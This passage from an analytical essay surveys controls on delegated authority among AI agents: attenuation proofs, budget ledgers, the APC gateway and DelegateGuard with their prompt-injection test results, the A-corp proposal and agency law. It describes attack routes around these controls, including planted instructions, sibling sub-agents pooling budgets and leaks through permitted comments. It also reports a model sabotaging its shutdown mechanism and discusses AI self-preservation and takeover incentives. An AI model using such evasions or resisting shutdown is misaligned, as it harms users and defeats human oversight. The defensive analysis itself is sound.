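We prove the claim by induction. It holds for n = 0 because the two grants are the same. Suppose it holds for gₙ, and the holder of gₙ issues gₙ₊₁. Then Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ Aₙ by the definition and Aₙ ⊆ A₀ by assumption, so Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ A₀. The same reasoning works for the conditions and the expiry time. Depth is a whole number that falls by at least one each time, so dₙ₊₁ ≤ dₙ − 1 ≤ d₀ − (n + 1). The claim therefore holds for every n. Since depth cannot fall below zero, the chain stops after at most d₀ steps.

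The mathematics is easy, but building software that meets its assumptions is hard. Grants must be impossible to forge, every action must pass through an enforcement point, and the enforcement point must understand every condition. Wei and Xiong give an example of how the last assumption fails. A policy that lets an agent send one summary to Alice is turned into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail server then checks only whether the credential is valid, so the restriction to Alice is lost even though each step checks something.

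The definition also allows a sub-agent to receive every action its parent has, since a set is a subset of itself, so only the depth has to shrink. Tomašev and colleagues ask an agent to pass on no more than the sub-task needs, which is stricter than the proof requires, and someone still has to decide what the sub-task needs.

### Two sub-agents and one budget

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 and has spent 10. It creates two sub-agents and gives each of them permission to spend up to 60. Each grant passes the test because it is narrower than the agent's own permission to spend the remaining 90. But together the sub-agents can spend 120, which could bring total spending to 130.

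The proof has no mistake in it. Attenuation compares each sub-agent with its parent and never compares two sub-agents with each other. That is enough for permissions, but budget shares have to be added up, as in the inequality from Ye and Tan. Wei and Xiong add a rule about timing, which requires the system to set each share aside at the moment it approves it. If s is the amount already spent and r₁, r₂, … are the amounts reserved for sub-agents, then for a budget B

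s + r₁ + r₂ + … ≤ B.

The first sub-agent's 60 brings the total to 70. The second request would bring it to 130, so the system refuses it or offers at most 30. If the first sub-agent finishes after spending 45, the system moves 45 from reserved to spent and releases the other 15.

Spending never exceeds B, however many sub-agents there are, because the inequality holds at the start and no later step can break it. The system approves a new reservation only if the inequality will still hold, and turning a reservation into spending leaves the total unchanged or lower. The system has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step, like the locked counter in Khan's tests. It also has to recognise a retried payment as the same payment, so that an agent whose connection drops does not pay twice.

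When money is reserved for the first sub-agent, the second may have to wait or make do with 30, even if the first spends only 20. A company could hand out smaller shares and top them up, but that would mean more requests to the ledger. An enforcement point can check attenuation from the chain of grants alone, but to check a budget it needs an up-to-date account of what everyone else has spent. Keeping that account is harder when the sub-agents belong to different companies, and Wei and Xiong list a shared ledger standard among the unsolved problems. If the ledger is unreachable, Wei and Xiong would have the system refuse the payment.

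Someone can also get around a per-task budget of 100 by splitting a job into ten tasks, each with a fresh budget, and spending 1,000. Wei and Xiong would therefore add a cap on the total spending of a user's agents across all tasks.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines attenuation with two other kinds of limit in a design called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC). In computer security, a "principal" is any person or program that can hold permissions. A gateway outside the AI model keeps a signed record of each session and checks every proposed action against it, so the model cannot change its own limits.

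An agent's scope in this record has four parts, written S = (R, A, D, X). They are the resources it may touch, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle and the combinations of actions it may not take. When an agent delegates, the gateway combines its scope with the scope set for the sub-agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data that are in both the coordinator's scope and the scope of the sub-agent's role, and it is subject to every banned combination from either. If the coordinator may read files and send email, and the role of translator covers reading and writing files, the translator may only read files. The gateway works out these limits, so a manipulated coordinator cannot pass on all its permissions, whereas with a macaroon it could. This protection depends on someone having written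 a sensible role.

Each session also has six ceilings, on delegation depth, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of separate domains and computing cost. Blast radius is an estimate of how much damage an agent could do. Each resource gets a score from 0 to 1, weighted 40 percent on how many people or systems it affects, 40 percent on how hard the damage is to undo and 20 percent on how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a production database 0.88. Ceilings can never rise along a chain of delegation. By default, each delegation lowers the ceiling on blast radius to 70 percent of its previous value, leaving about a third of the original after three delegations.

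The ban on combinations addresses a problem that narrowing alone cannot solve. An agent may need to read confidential contracts for one part of a job and email outsiders for another. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let an attacker email the contracts out. APC records the types of action taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a banned pair. Attackers can sometimes avoid a banned pair by adding a step, such as copying the text into a file and sending that through an internal message, so the list of banned combinations can also include sequences of three or more actions.

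### Sub-agents working in parallel

Muruaga proves that the blast radius cannot grow as authority moves down a chain. For this purpose, an agent's blast radius is the set of resources that lie within its scope and whose scores fit under what is left of its ceiling:

BR(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(pᵢ) − used(pᵢ)}

The sub-agent's scope lies inside its parent's, so it can reach no resource that its parent cannot. Its ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and it starts with its parent's use already counted against that ceiling, so it cannot have more left to use than its parent does. The same reasoning applies to each further delegation in the chain.

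This proof has the same gap as the basic proof of attenuation. The theorem limits what each agent can use, but not what several sub-agents can use in total. In the earlier example, the parent has a ceiling of 100 and has used 10. If it creates two sub-agents with ceilings of 70, each inherits the 10 already used and has 60 left. Both satisfy the theorem, since 60 is less than the parent's remaining 90, but together they can use 120.

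A single counter for the whole session would close the gap, and Muruaga's gateway would be a natural place to keep it, but the proof requires only that each sub-agent's count start from its parent's use. Muruaga concludes that an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can do no more damage than that sub-agent's scope and budget allow. This is right for one sub-agent, but an attacker who takes over two siblings gets both budgets.

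A second theorem, about banned combinations, does cover agents working at the same time, but it assumes that the gateway checks their actions one by one. Suppose the combination of reading a contract and sending an email is banned, and two sub-agents each request one of these actions at the same moment. If the gateway checks both requests against the same history, neither completes the banned pair, so both go through. Queuing the requests prevents this, and the queue should rarely be long because each check takes well under a millisecond. The theorem also assumes that the list of banned combinations is complete, which no software can guarantee.

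### Attacks inserted by hand

Muruaga tested APC on 3,154 instances. Most come from InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo, three public collections of attacks on AI agents. The rest are 99 delegation scenarios and 43 variants of attacks that Muruaga designed. Some AgentDojo situations count twice because the sets Muruaga used to measure security and useful work overlap.

The InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench tests gave APC a session history and a harmful action, and recorded whether APC blocked the action. The AgentDojo test used a live model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack settings. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call directly, as if the attacker had completely fooled the model. The result therefore excludes the model's own resistance and measures only what the gateway stops.

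| Collection | Kind of attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent (544 cases) | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent (510 cases) | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench (200 cases) | Disruption | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench (200 cases) | Stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
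| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation of records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

APC stopped every data theft in InjecAgent, but only when its list of banned pairs was complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9 percent of the thefts succeeded. Most direct-harm attacks succeeded even with the full list, because they need only one action that the agent already has permission to take, and APC doesn't examine an action's details, such as the account number on a payment.

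In AgentDojo, 18 attacks got through. Twelve created a false calendar event and two altered a scheduled payment, all during tasks that legitimately involved the same type of action. The other four deleted files, because the list did not ban reading followed by deleting. Muruaga's own attacks showed that an attacker can also read the data in one session and send it out in the next, because the history resets each session.

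These results support the ban on combinations much better than they support attenuation. An attack on a single agent involves no delegation, so narrowing along a chain contributed little to the fall in data theft. Progent, an earlier system that restricts the tools of individual agents, also stopped every attack in Muruaga's comparison on AgentDojo, with similar task completion in the office and banking settings. The direct evidence on chains comes from the 99 delegation scenarios, which run from two to eight steps. All of them produced the expected result, but Muruaga wrote them, and the list of what they cover does not include siblings spending at the same time.

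APC also stopped some legitimate work. Muruaga ran 949 pairings of a user's task with an attack, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without APC, the agent completed about 84 percent of the users' tasks. Completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when APC refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human gave that approval. With approval available, completion fell by 13 points on Slack tasks but hardly at all on travel tasks.

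Whether this is a good trade depends on what a leak would cost. In the earlier example, a task is worth $10 and a leak costs $10,000. Losing 8.6 points of completion then costs 86 cents per task on average, so APC pays for itself if it prevents more than about one leak in 11,600 tasks. Muruaga cites a public competition in which planted instructions worked on all 13 leading models tested, with success rates between 0.5 and 8.5 percent. At the lowest rate, if each success caused a $10,000 leak, one attempt in every 58 tasks would be enough to justify the cost of APC. An agent that reads strangers' web pages could easily face that many attempts. For an agent that only adds up internal expense reports, the lost work probably costs more than the leaks would.

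### Limits on purpose and destination

In the DelegateGuard system built by Tran-Truong and colleagues, a grant specifies its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the operations it may perform, where it may send data, and a delegation depth. A sub-agent's purpose must fall within its parent's. For example, an agent asked to summarise a contract can create a sub-agent to format the summary, but not one to negotiate with the other party.

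Suppose that contract contains a hidden instruction to send all its restrictive clauses to an outside web address. The formatting agent may handle confidential clauses, but only to transform them and return them to the user. If it tries to follow the instruction, DelegateGuard blocks the transfer because the address is not on the agent's list, and the summary still reaches the user. The agent cannot get around this by creating a helper with access to the address, because the helper's list can contain only what is on the agent's own list.

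Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with 45 attacks, covering every combination of five kinds of office work, three places to plant an instruction and three types of violation. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the attacks, respectively. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. Its rules forbid all these actions by name, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

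In a harder test, agents built on the Qwen model exchanged messages over several rounds and could try again after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced data leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs (84 percent) to nine (20 percent). Agents using it also completed all 45 runs that had no attack.

All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. The attacker gets the agent to put the secret in that comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system can prevent such a leak if it ignores what a message says and how long it is. Such a system must allow harmless comments, and it can't distinguish them from ones containing a secret, so it allows both. APC has a similar problem. When a task requires both reading private material and publishing something, the person who starts the session can exempt that pair of actions from the ban, but the exemption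 also allows the leak.

Checking the content of messages would help, but a crude filter blocks too many legitimate ones. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried a filter that blocked any message containing the secret text. It stopped every leak in a set of 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate messages, because the user had asked for that information. They suggest combining DelegateGuard with a better filter, used only for destinations that outsiders can see.

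The purpose limit probably contributes less than the limits on data and destinations. An agent states the purpose of its own actions, so a manipulated agent can name an approved one. When Tran-Truong and colleagues tried this attack, it failed only because the other limits still applied. A simple list of approved destinations did as well as DelegateGuard against leaks in the set of 26 cases. DelegateGuard did better in ten further cases, where an agent sent the wrong data to an approved destination or kept working after the user had cancelled the task.

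The system's protection also depends on how narrow the first grant is. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to the original grant, as a hurried administrator might, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Every sub-agent still stayed within the limits of that grant, as the induction proof guarantees.

### Checking thousands of chains

Other tests check only whether software applies attenuation correctly. Wei and Xiong describe a technical report by Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique on cA2A, which adds attenuation to the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A2A lets agents from different companies find one another and exchange tasks. Its signed "agent cards" establish who an agent claims to be, but they do not limit the authority it receives. The report describes checks on 5,400 generated delegation chains. It also says that the software rejected grants replayed within a chain or spliced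 in from another one, and that verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

The Agent Identity Protocol, described in *AIP* (2026), gave similar results, rejecting all 600 attempted attacks. It can issue a compact token for a single step or a longer one that records the whole chain. Only the longer token caught agents that exceeded their delegation depth or tried to avoid leaving an audit trail. The protocol in *InterSAGE* (2026) catches these too. Unlike AIP, it also stops the company operating an agent from widening the agent's powers.

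Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a simulated health-care reimbursement system with four parties. Each agent signs its requests, and the receiving agent checks the signature separately from the evidence of authority inherited along the chain. The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack, but a separate test of the delegation path showed that nothing in the system narrowed authority as it passed from one agent to the next. A valid signature can prove who sent a request without showing that the sender was entitled to make it. Donno and colleagues conclude that a stronger system would need attenuation and a way to verify where the authority came from.

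The 5,400 chains and the 45 DelegateGuard attacks therefore provide different kinds of evidence. Comparing two grants is mechanical, and a correct program should get it right every time. The chain tests are a good reason to think that engineers can enforce attenuation quickly and reliably, but they don't show how much harm attenuation prevents. DelegateGuard's nine leaks and its over-broad grant are more informative about that, even though the sample is small and the models are weak.

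### Half an inheritance

Trust law treats passing on part of an interest the same as passing on all of it. The assignment in Kelly v. Kelly covered only half of the husband's interest, and it still did not bind the trustee. Under a spendthrift clause, the grandson cannot sell even one of his twelve payments.

The strictness makes sense for a trust because a beneficiary who could sell one payment today could sell another tomorrow, until nothing was left. The settlor also wants the money to support the grandson, and the grandson doesn't need to share his rights with anyone to be supported. A principal, however, usually wants a piece of work done, and giving a sub-agent a small part of the agent's authority may be the best way to do it.

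The trust rule, however, is much easier to administer. The bank does not have to decide which part of the grandson's interest a buyer needs, or which combinations of rights would be dangerous for a buyer to hold. It also does not have to add up the shares of several buyers, because it owes them nothing. A company that allows attenuation must do all of this, and must keep an accurate running total whenever two of its agents spend from the same budget.

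## The case for agent-run companies free to transfer their assets

Attenuation and a ban on delegation both fix an agent's limits before it starts work. A third approach gives a group of agents a company with its own money and lets them decide what to pass on. Its supporters expect the agents to be careful because they need the money themselves.

### What a company may sell

Unlike the grandson, who owns only a claim on the bank, a company owns its property outright and can spend its money without going through a trustee. Section 122 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, lets a corporation buy, hold, sell and pledge property of any kind.

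Owners can write limits into a company's constitution, but these mostly bind insiders. Suppose the constitution forbids the directors to sell the company's servers, and they sell them to a buyer who knows nothing of the ban. Section 40 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 protects a buyer who deals in good faith, and the buyer doesn't have to ask whether the directors are breaking an internal rule. Delaware's section 124 is similar, though a shareholder who acts in time can ask a court to stop the sale. Otherwise the buyer keeps the servers and the owners can only pursue the directors, whereas a spendthrift clause puts the risk on the buyer.

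Delaware's section 271 restricts transfers more firmly, requiring a majority vote of a company's shares before it sells all or substantially all of its assets. Courts take "substantially all" to mean nearly everything, so a manager can waste the money on many small purchases without a vote. A spendthrift clause forbids pledging, but section 272 lets directors pledge everything the company owns to a lender without a vote, unless the company's charter requires one.

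Section 202 allows restrictions on the transfer of shares, such as requiring an owner to offer them to the other owners first or to get the company's consent to a sale. A restriction binds a buyer who knows about it or could have read it on the share certificate. A share resembles a beneficial interest, but the owner's creditors can still attach it, and the restriction doesn't limit what the company does with its own money.

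The closest thing in company law to a spendthrift clause is the asset lock of the UK's community interest company, a form created in 2004 for businesses that serve a social purpose. The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005 forbid such a company to transfer assets for less than full value unless the transfer benefits the community or goes to a charity or other asset-locked body that the company's articles name or the regulator approves. A company with a minibus worth £10,000 may therefore sell it for £10,000 but may not give it to a director's cousin. The owners cannot remove the lock by voting to turn the business into an ordinary company.

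| Rule | What it restricts | Sale at a fair price | Creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spendthrift clause | The beneficiary's interest | Not binding on the trustee | Mostly shut out until the beneficiary is paid |
| Delaware shareholder vote | Sale of nearly all the company's assets | Allowed with a majority vote | Not shut out |
| Delaware share restriction | An owner's shares | Depends on the terms | Not shut out |
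| UK asset lock | The company's assets | Allowed | Not shut out |

Unlike the spendthrift clause, the asset lock allows sales at a fair price and stops only gifts and sales below that price. This looser rule may be more useful for an agent. A purchasing agent under an asset lock could pay a translator the market rate but couldn't give its whole budget to a stranger for nothing. However, somebody would have to judge the fair price, and the lock would not stop an agent from copying a permission.

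### The A-corp, step by step

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The proposal contains no asset lock.

A human sets up the A-corp and discloses that they own it. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only once it appears in a public register. The owner gives an AI manager a master key, a secret digital code that lets the manager spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits, within the law.

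The manager can then issue revocable tokens, which are grants limited by time, size or purpose. In one example, an AI asked to improve a household's internet connection creates seventeen copies of itself. One copy may inspect the network settings but not change them. Another may look into outside services but not pay for them, and a third may spend up to $100. The manager can also give a token to another A-corp.

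Outsiders check these tokens against a public registry, much as web browsers verify websites. Arbel and colleagues expect each check to take a fraction of a second. The registry could list what kinds of asset an agent may deal in, how much it may commit and when its authority ends. If an agent with a $10,000 limit tried to spend $12,000, the transaction would fail.

The buyer in the server example could safely ignore the company's internal limits, but a business dealing with an A-corp could see the A-corp's limits in the registry. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require businesses to check the registry, and might make any business that fails to check share liability for harm. They don't think voluntary checks would be enough, partly because some buyers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and partly because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with anyone.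 A registry like this could also enforce an asset lock or a complete ban on delegation. The A-corp differs from the earlier approaches mainly in that the manager sets the limits on its sub-agents and can change them at any time.

In return, the A-corp has to accept responsibility for everything done with its credentials. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid responsibility for an employee who acts far outside the job, but an A-corp couldn't, because the sub-agent doesn't legally exist separately from the company.

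### Why a manager might delegate carefully

The argument for leaving the manager free to transfer assets starts from what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and without computing power it can't run at all. AI safety researchers usually find this worrying, because it suggests that agents with very different goals will all try to acquire resources. Arbel and colleagues see it as a way to control agents, because if a company that courts can reach holds an agent's resources, the courts can threaten to take them.

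The same threat should make the manager careful about sharing authority. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the master key. If it shares the key, the other copy may spend the money on the flight to Copenhagen, so it starts with a small permission, such as letting the other copy book the cheapest car to the airport. It can grant more if it learns that they can work together. The Copenhagen copy accepts these terms because it can't do anything without access to an A-corp's money.

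An agent can trust exact copies of itself with the key if it wants users to be helped, because the copies want the same thing. But if it wants to be the one who helps, its copies are competitors and may be risky partners. Sub-agents with quite different goals can still do limited jobs. They can't receive wages, since they have no legal identity, but the manager can let them use some of the company's resources for their own purposes.

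Managers will sometimes misjudge their partners, but Arbel and colleagues expect selection to leave the companies that delegate well. If a manager gives broad authority to a rival, both will rush to spend the company's money before the other does, and the company will soon have none left. Developers will build models less likely to ruin their companies, and users will learn which models to hire. "In equilibrium", Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent with consistent goals, which the law can then deter by threatening its assets.

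An A-corp has one advantage over attenuation for the coordinator that needs a Hungarian translator. If the translator belongs to another A-corp, the two companies can make an enforceable contract, and each has assets to lose if it breaks the agreement. Attenuation limits what the translator can do but gives nobody a reason to choose a good one.

### No legal recourse

Under a spendthrift clause, the grandson can make the same foolish bargain every month without binding the bank. An A-corp gives its manager no such protection. If the manager grants broad authority to an agent that misuses it, the manager has "no legal recourse", because the only legal test is whether the company's credentials authorised the act. Arbel and colleagues intend this, because a manager that could reverse its mistakes would have less reason to avoid them.

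The grandmother adds the clause because she expects her grandson to choose badly. The A-corp arrangement instead depends on managers usually choosing well once they have something to lose, and on failure removing those that don't.

But the money lost in those failures belongs to human owners. Suppose a hundred people each put $10,000 into a separate A-corp, and five of the managers hand their master key to a fraudster. The remaining 95 companies may be better run on average than the original hundred, but five people have lost a total of $50,000. Selection doesn't help those five, and the others learn from the failures only if someone works out why they happened. A spendthrift rule would have saved the $50,000, but it might also have prevented useful delegation in the other 95 companies. An owner with one A-corp and no savings would probably prefer the spendthrift rule, while an investor with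 a small stake in each of the hundred might not.

Selection also favors whatever keeps a company in business, which is not always honest or careful delegation. An A-corp that harms people without getting caught survives just as well as one that harms nobody. The argument therefore depends on courts and investigators finding most of the harm. The A-corp's signed record of every action would help them, but only if the harmful act went through the company.

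In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects automation to make company law more like trust law. As software takes over business decisions, human managers exercise less judgement and mainly protect the property, which makes them more like trustees than directors. If Fagan is right, human owners may want stricter limits on transfer as their companies become more automated. Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, would give the AI manager wide discretion.

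### An agent that expects to be shut down

An agent that expects to be switched off tonight has little reason to protect money for tomorrow. Salib and Goldstein, two of the A-corp's proposers, argue similarly in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that legal penalties won't deter an AI that already expects humans to shut it down or reprogram it, because it has nothing more to lose.

Their solution is to let AIs make contracts and own property, so that peaceful trade becomes worth more than conflict. In their model, an AI gains 5,000 by attacking humans who are not attacking it, after which the game ends. Each honest trade gains it 3, and both sides can trade again. Trading becomes the better choice after 1,667 rounds, since

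3 × 1,667 = 5,001 > 5,000.

An agent facing shutdown may not get that many rounds. If there is a chance c that it is switched off after each trade, it can expect 1/c trades on average, so trading is better only if

3/c > 5,000, or c < 0.0006.

The chance of shutdown has to be below 0.06 percent per trade, or about one in 1,667. The payoffs are made up for illustration, but the result shows that the number of trades matters more than the number of days. An agent that makes ten trades an hour reaches 1,667 trades in a week. An agent created for a single afternoon's work falls far short of that number, and many sub-agents exist for even less time.

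Arbel and colleagues reply that the A-corp's survival is what matters. If a developer shuts down one copy of Claude but the company continues, the company keeps its property, contracts and reputation. A manager that wants the company to achieve something will therefore protect the company's assets even on the manager's last day, much as an employee about to retire may still care about the firm.

They cite some evidence that AIs can care about more than the copy that is running. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than the model itself. When a prompt told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. This suggests that some models treat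 having other copies as a form of survival. But the test involved no company or property, so it is weak evidence that a model would care about an A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues accept that an agent may care about its own existence as well as the company's, and they don't claim to have solved the problem. They acknowledge in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take all the company's assets as dividends and close it. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp would rather keep its agents motivated by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. But the agents couldn't enforce such a promise, since only the A-corp can sue. A manager that distrusts its owner has the same reason to spend the money early as one that expects to be shut down.

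### An agent that doesn't need the company

Arbel and colleagues assume only that an agent acts as if it has goals and can recognise that losing its resources would frustrate them. They don't assume that it fears death or is attached to its company. Their assumption is fairly modest, but it still requires the agent to have a goal that will keep needing resources.

Suppose an A-corp holds $50,000 and its agent's only goal is to book a $400 flight. Once the agent has booked the flight, it has no use for the remaining $49,600. If a stranger offers to make the booking faster in exchange for the master key, the agent can agree without losing anything it values, but the human owner would lose nearly everything. This problem could be common, because most agents today receive tasks much more like this one than like running a business for ten years.

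The reply is that selection and training can produce managers with longer-term goals. Companies will fail if their agents neglect them, and developers could train AIs on how well an entire A-corp performs instead of rewarding each model separately. This might well work for ordinary carelessness, which happens often and leaves a clear record. The reply is less convincing for planted instructions, which defeat this incentive as well as the threat of forfeiture. Training can make models harder to fool, but attackers also learn, and a single successful attack is very profitable when the manager is free to transfer everything at once.

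Training an AI to value its company's survival also has a drawback, because the AI manager, which controls the company's bank account, may then oppose an owner who wants to close the company.

### Great harm in a single act

Suppose an A-corp holds $50,000 and can cause $10 million of damage in an afternoon, for instance by leaking a hospital's patient records. A court can take the $50,000, but any damage beyond that costs the company nothing. The owner might have to pay more in some cases, such as when the company had far too little capital for its activities, but that threat deters the owner rather than the agent. Selection doesn't help either, because it removes the company after the harm is done.

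Arbel and colleagues list one-shot catastrophes among the objections they intend to answer, but their replies address three others: that they treat AIs too much like humans, that AIs might turn on humans after a long period of good behaviour, and that AIs might end up controlling the economy. Their reply to the second comes closest to addressing one-shot catastrophes. They argue that agents in A-corps would gather resources where authorities can see them, so courts could confiscate the assets of dangerous companies. They also argue that honest trade would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would help defend it.

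These points are reasonable for an agent that has to build up wealth before it can do serious damage, because the build-up gives others time to react. They don't apply to an agent that can already do the damage with the access it has, since other A-corps can't defend a hospital, for example, against a leak they learn about afterwards.

Salib and Goldstein admit that incentives eventually fail for very powerful AIs. In their example, humans and AIs fight over the world's resources, each side has an even chance of winning, and the war destroys a fifth of everything. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting (half of the remaining 80 percent), so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives each of them more. An AI that was certain to win at no cost would have no reason to accept such a split, unless it gained enough from trading with humans.

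They would therefore attach duties to an AI's rights. An AI could lose its right to hold property if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, or used its wealth to buy weapons or political influence. It might also have to keep records of how it used its computing power. These duties are limits set from outside, and some directly restrict what the AI may buy. So even writers who favour property rights for AIs propose something closer to a spendthrift clause when one mistake could be catastrophic. Their case for freedom is much stronger for ordinary purchases, where a bad choice costs a few hundred dollars and the manager will make many more purchases.

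### Can an AI own property now?

An AI cannot own property under current American law. According to the AI Frontiers commentary *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), AI systems are not legal persons with rights and duties of their own. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems are themselves property, and that their owners can take whatever they earn. Even when nobody can trace the owner of an AI running on a cloud service, Fagan would not let the AI own itself, and would generally give it to the first party to access the software and take custody of it.

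Four states have gone further and banned AI personhood by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and, since then, Tennessee. Legislators have introduced such bills in twelve states since 2022. The bans change little for now because AI systems had no legal rights, but they prevent judges from recognising such rights later.

A ban on AI personhood doesn't necessarily prevent an A-corp, since the company would own the property and the AI would only manage it. AI Frontiers notes that the existing bans leave open whether a non-person can run a corporation. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so an AI could not sit on the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies governed by software, under laws written for groups that manage money together on a blockchain. Tennessee does so even though it denies that an AI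 can be a person.

Newer bills would close this gap. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would forbid an AI to own or control any property, including financial accounts, and would void its appointment as a director, officer or manager. An A-corp could not work under those rules, because the AI manager's master key gives it control of the company's accounts. The bill appears to have lapsed, since Missouri was not among the states with a ban in September, months after its regular legislative session had ended.

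Similar bills in Ohio and Wisconsin would stop AIs from owning property or holding corporate office. The Wisconsin bill seems to have failed, since AI Frontiers writes that it "would have" done this. Ohio's personhood bill had not become law by September, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before the December deadline. If the bill misses that deadline, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next legislature.

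## The case for agency law as the closer model

Even if an AI system could own property, the role of beneficiary would suit it badly, because a beneficiary receives money for his own use and an AI agent receives money to use for someone else. A beneficiary who wastes a $1,000 trust payment has wronged nobody, but a purchasing agent that wastes $500 has failed at its job. The law about acting for other people is mainly agency law, which has its own rules on delegating authority.

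Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's program to book her three nights in a Lisbon hotel for no more than $600. That program hires another company's hotel program, which books a non-refundable room for $900. If her grant of authority banned delegation as strictly as a spendthrift clause bans assignment, the hotel program would have no power over her money, and the hotel could not collect even the $600 she was happy to pay. Agency law gives a more detailed answer about who bears the extra $300.

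### A beneficiary needs someone to sue

The classical rule that Crawford examines requires every trust to have identifiable beneficiaries with standing, the right to bring a claim in court. English courts have insisted on this since Morice v. Bishop of Durham (1804). Crawford argues that the rule's real purpose was enforcement, because it ensured that somebody with a legal claim was watching the trustee. If the bank skips a payment, the grandson will notice and can sue.

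The law now allows exceptions, such as trusts for animals and for cryopreserved bodies, and Crawford thinks a trust to maintain an AI companion is most likely valid too. A companion is at least a little like a beneficiary, since the trustee spends the money on its upkeep. But it can't sue a trustee who stops paying for its servers. Crawford would therefore put such trusts in a separate category, with stricter duties for trustees, more oversight, and limits on how long the trusts can last and how much money they can hold.

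The travel program is even less like a beneficiary than the companion is. It has no claim to enforce, and the $600 isn't for its upkeep. The traveller will notice the overspending and complain, so she is in the beneficiary's position.

### When an agent may hire a sub-agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises the American rules, which come mostly from court decisions. It defines agency as a relationship in which the principal and agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent has to put the principal's interests first.

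An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and who pays FedEx $150 when UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the boss stressed the urgency and didn't mention price. The answer changes when the principal states a limit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an agent who may spend $100 on postage but spends $150. If the extra spending was unauthorised, the agent owes the $50 difference. By the same reasoning, a human travel agent who booked the $900 room would owe the traveller $300.

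An agent needs separate authority to hire someone else to do its work. Lawyers quote the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate cannot delegate. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sets out two exceptions from the Restatement's commentary on section 3.15. An agent may appoint a sub-agent if the principal's words or conduct give it good reason to think the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency, when it cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. The coordinator that needed a Hungarian translator at three in the morning would probably fail the emergency test if it could have woken someone by phone.

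Consent can be implied. If the travel company says on its website that it books through partner programs, and the traveller goes ahead, she has probably agreed to the hotel program. She probably hasn't agreed if she chose this company because it promised not to share her passport details with anyone else.

This default looks like a spendthrift clause, but it protects the principal's own choice of whom to trust, so the principal can waive it at any time.

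Section 3.15 also makes the agent who appoints a sub-agent responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. The traveller could therefore claim her $300 from whoever is responsible for the travel program, without proving that it chose the hotel program carelessly. The travel company could then try to recover the money from the hotel program's company.

Kolt raises several questions that these rules leave open for software, such as whether an AI agent may hire a human, and whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that hired it or also to the human principal. Reporting matters in the Lisbon example because if the hotel program tells only the travel program about the $900 price, the traveller may first see it on her card statement.

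A principal can also revoke an agent's authority at any time. Under section 3.10 this is true even if the principal promised not to, although the principal may owe damages for breaking the promise. Desai and Riedl describe this power as an important way to manage agents, because an agent who wants to keep the job will try to please the principal. That incentive may not work on a program, but revocation still prevents further spending. However, the traveller may not know the hotel program exists. Cancelling the travel program's access won't cancel the room, and it won't help much if the hotel program has its own copy of her card details.

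### What the hotel is entitled to believe

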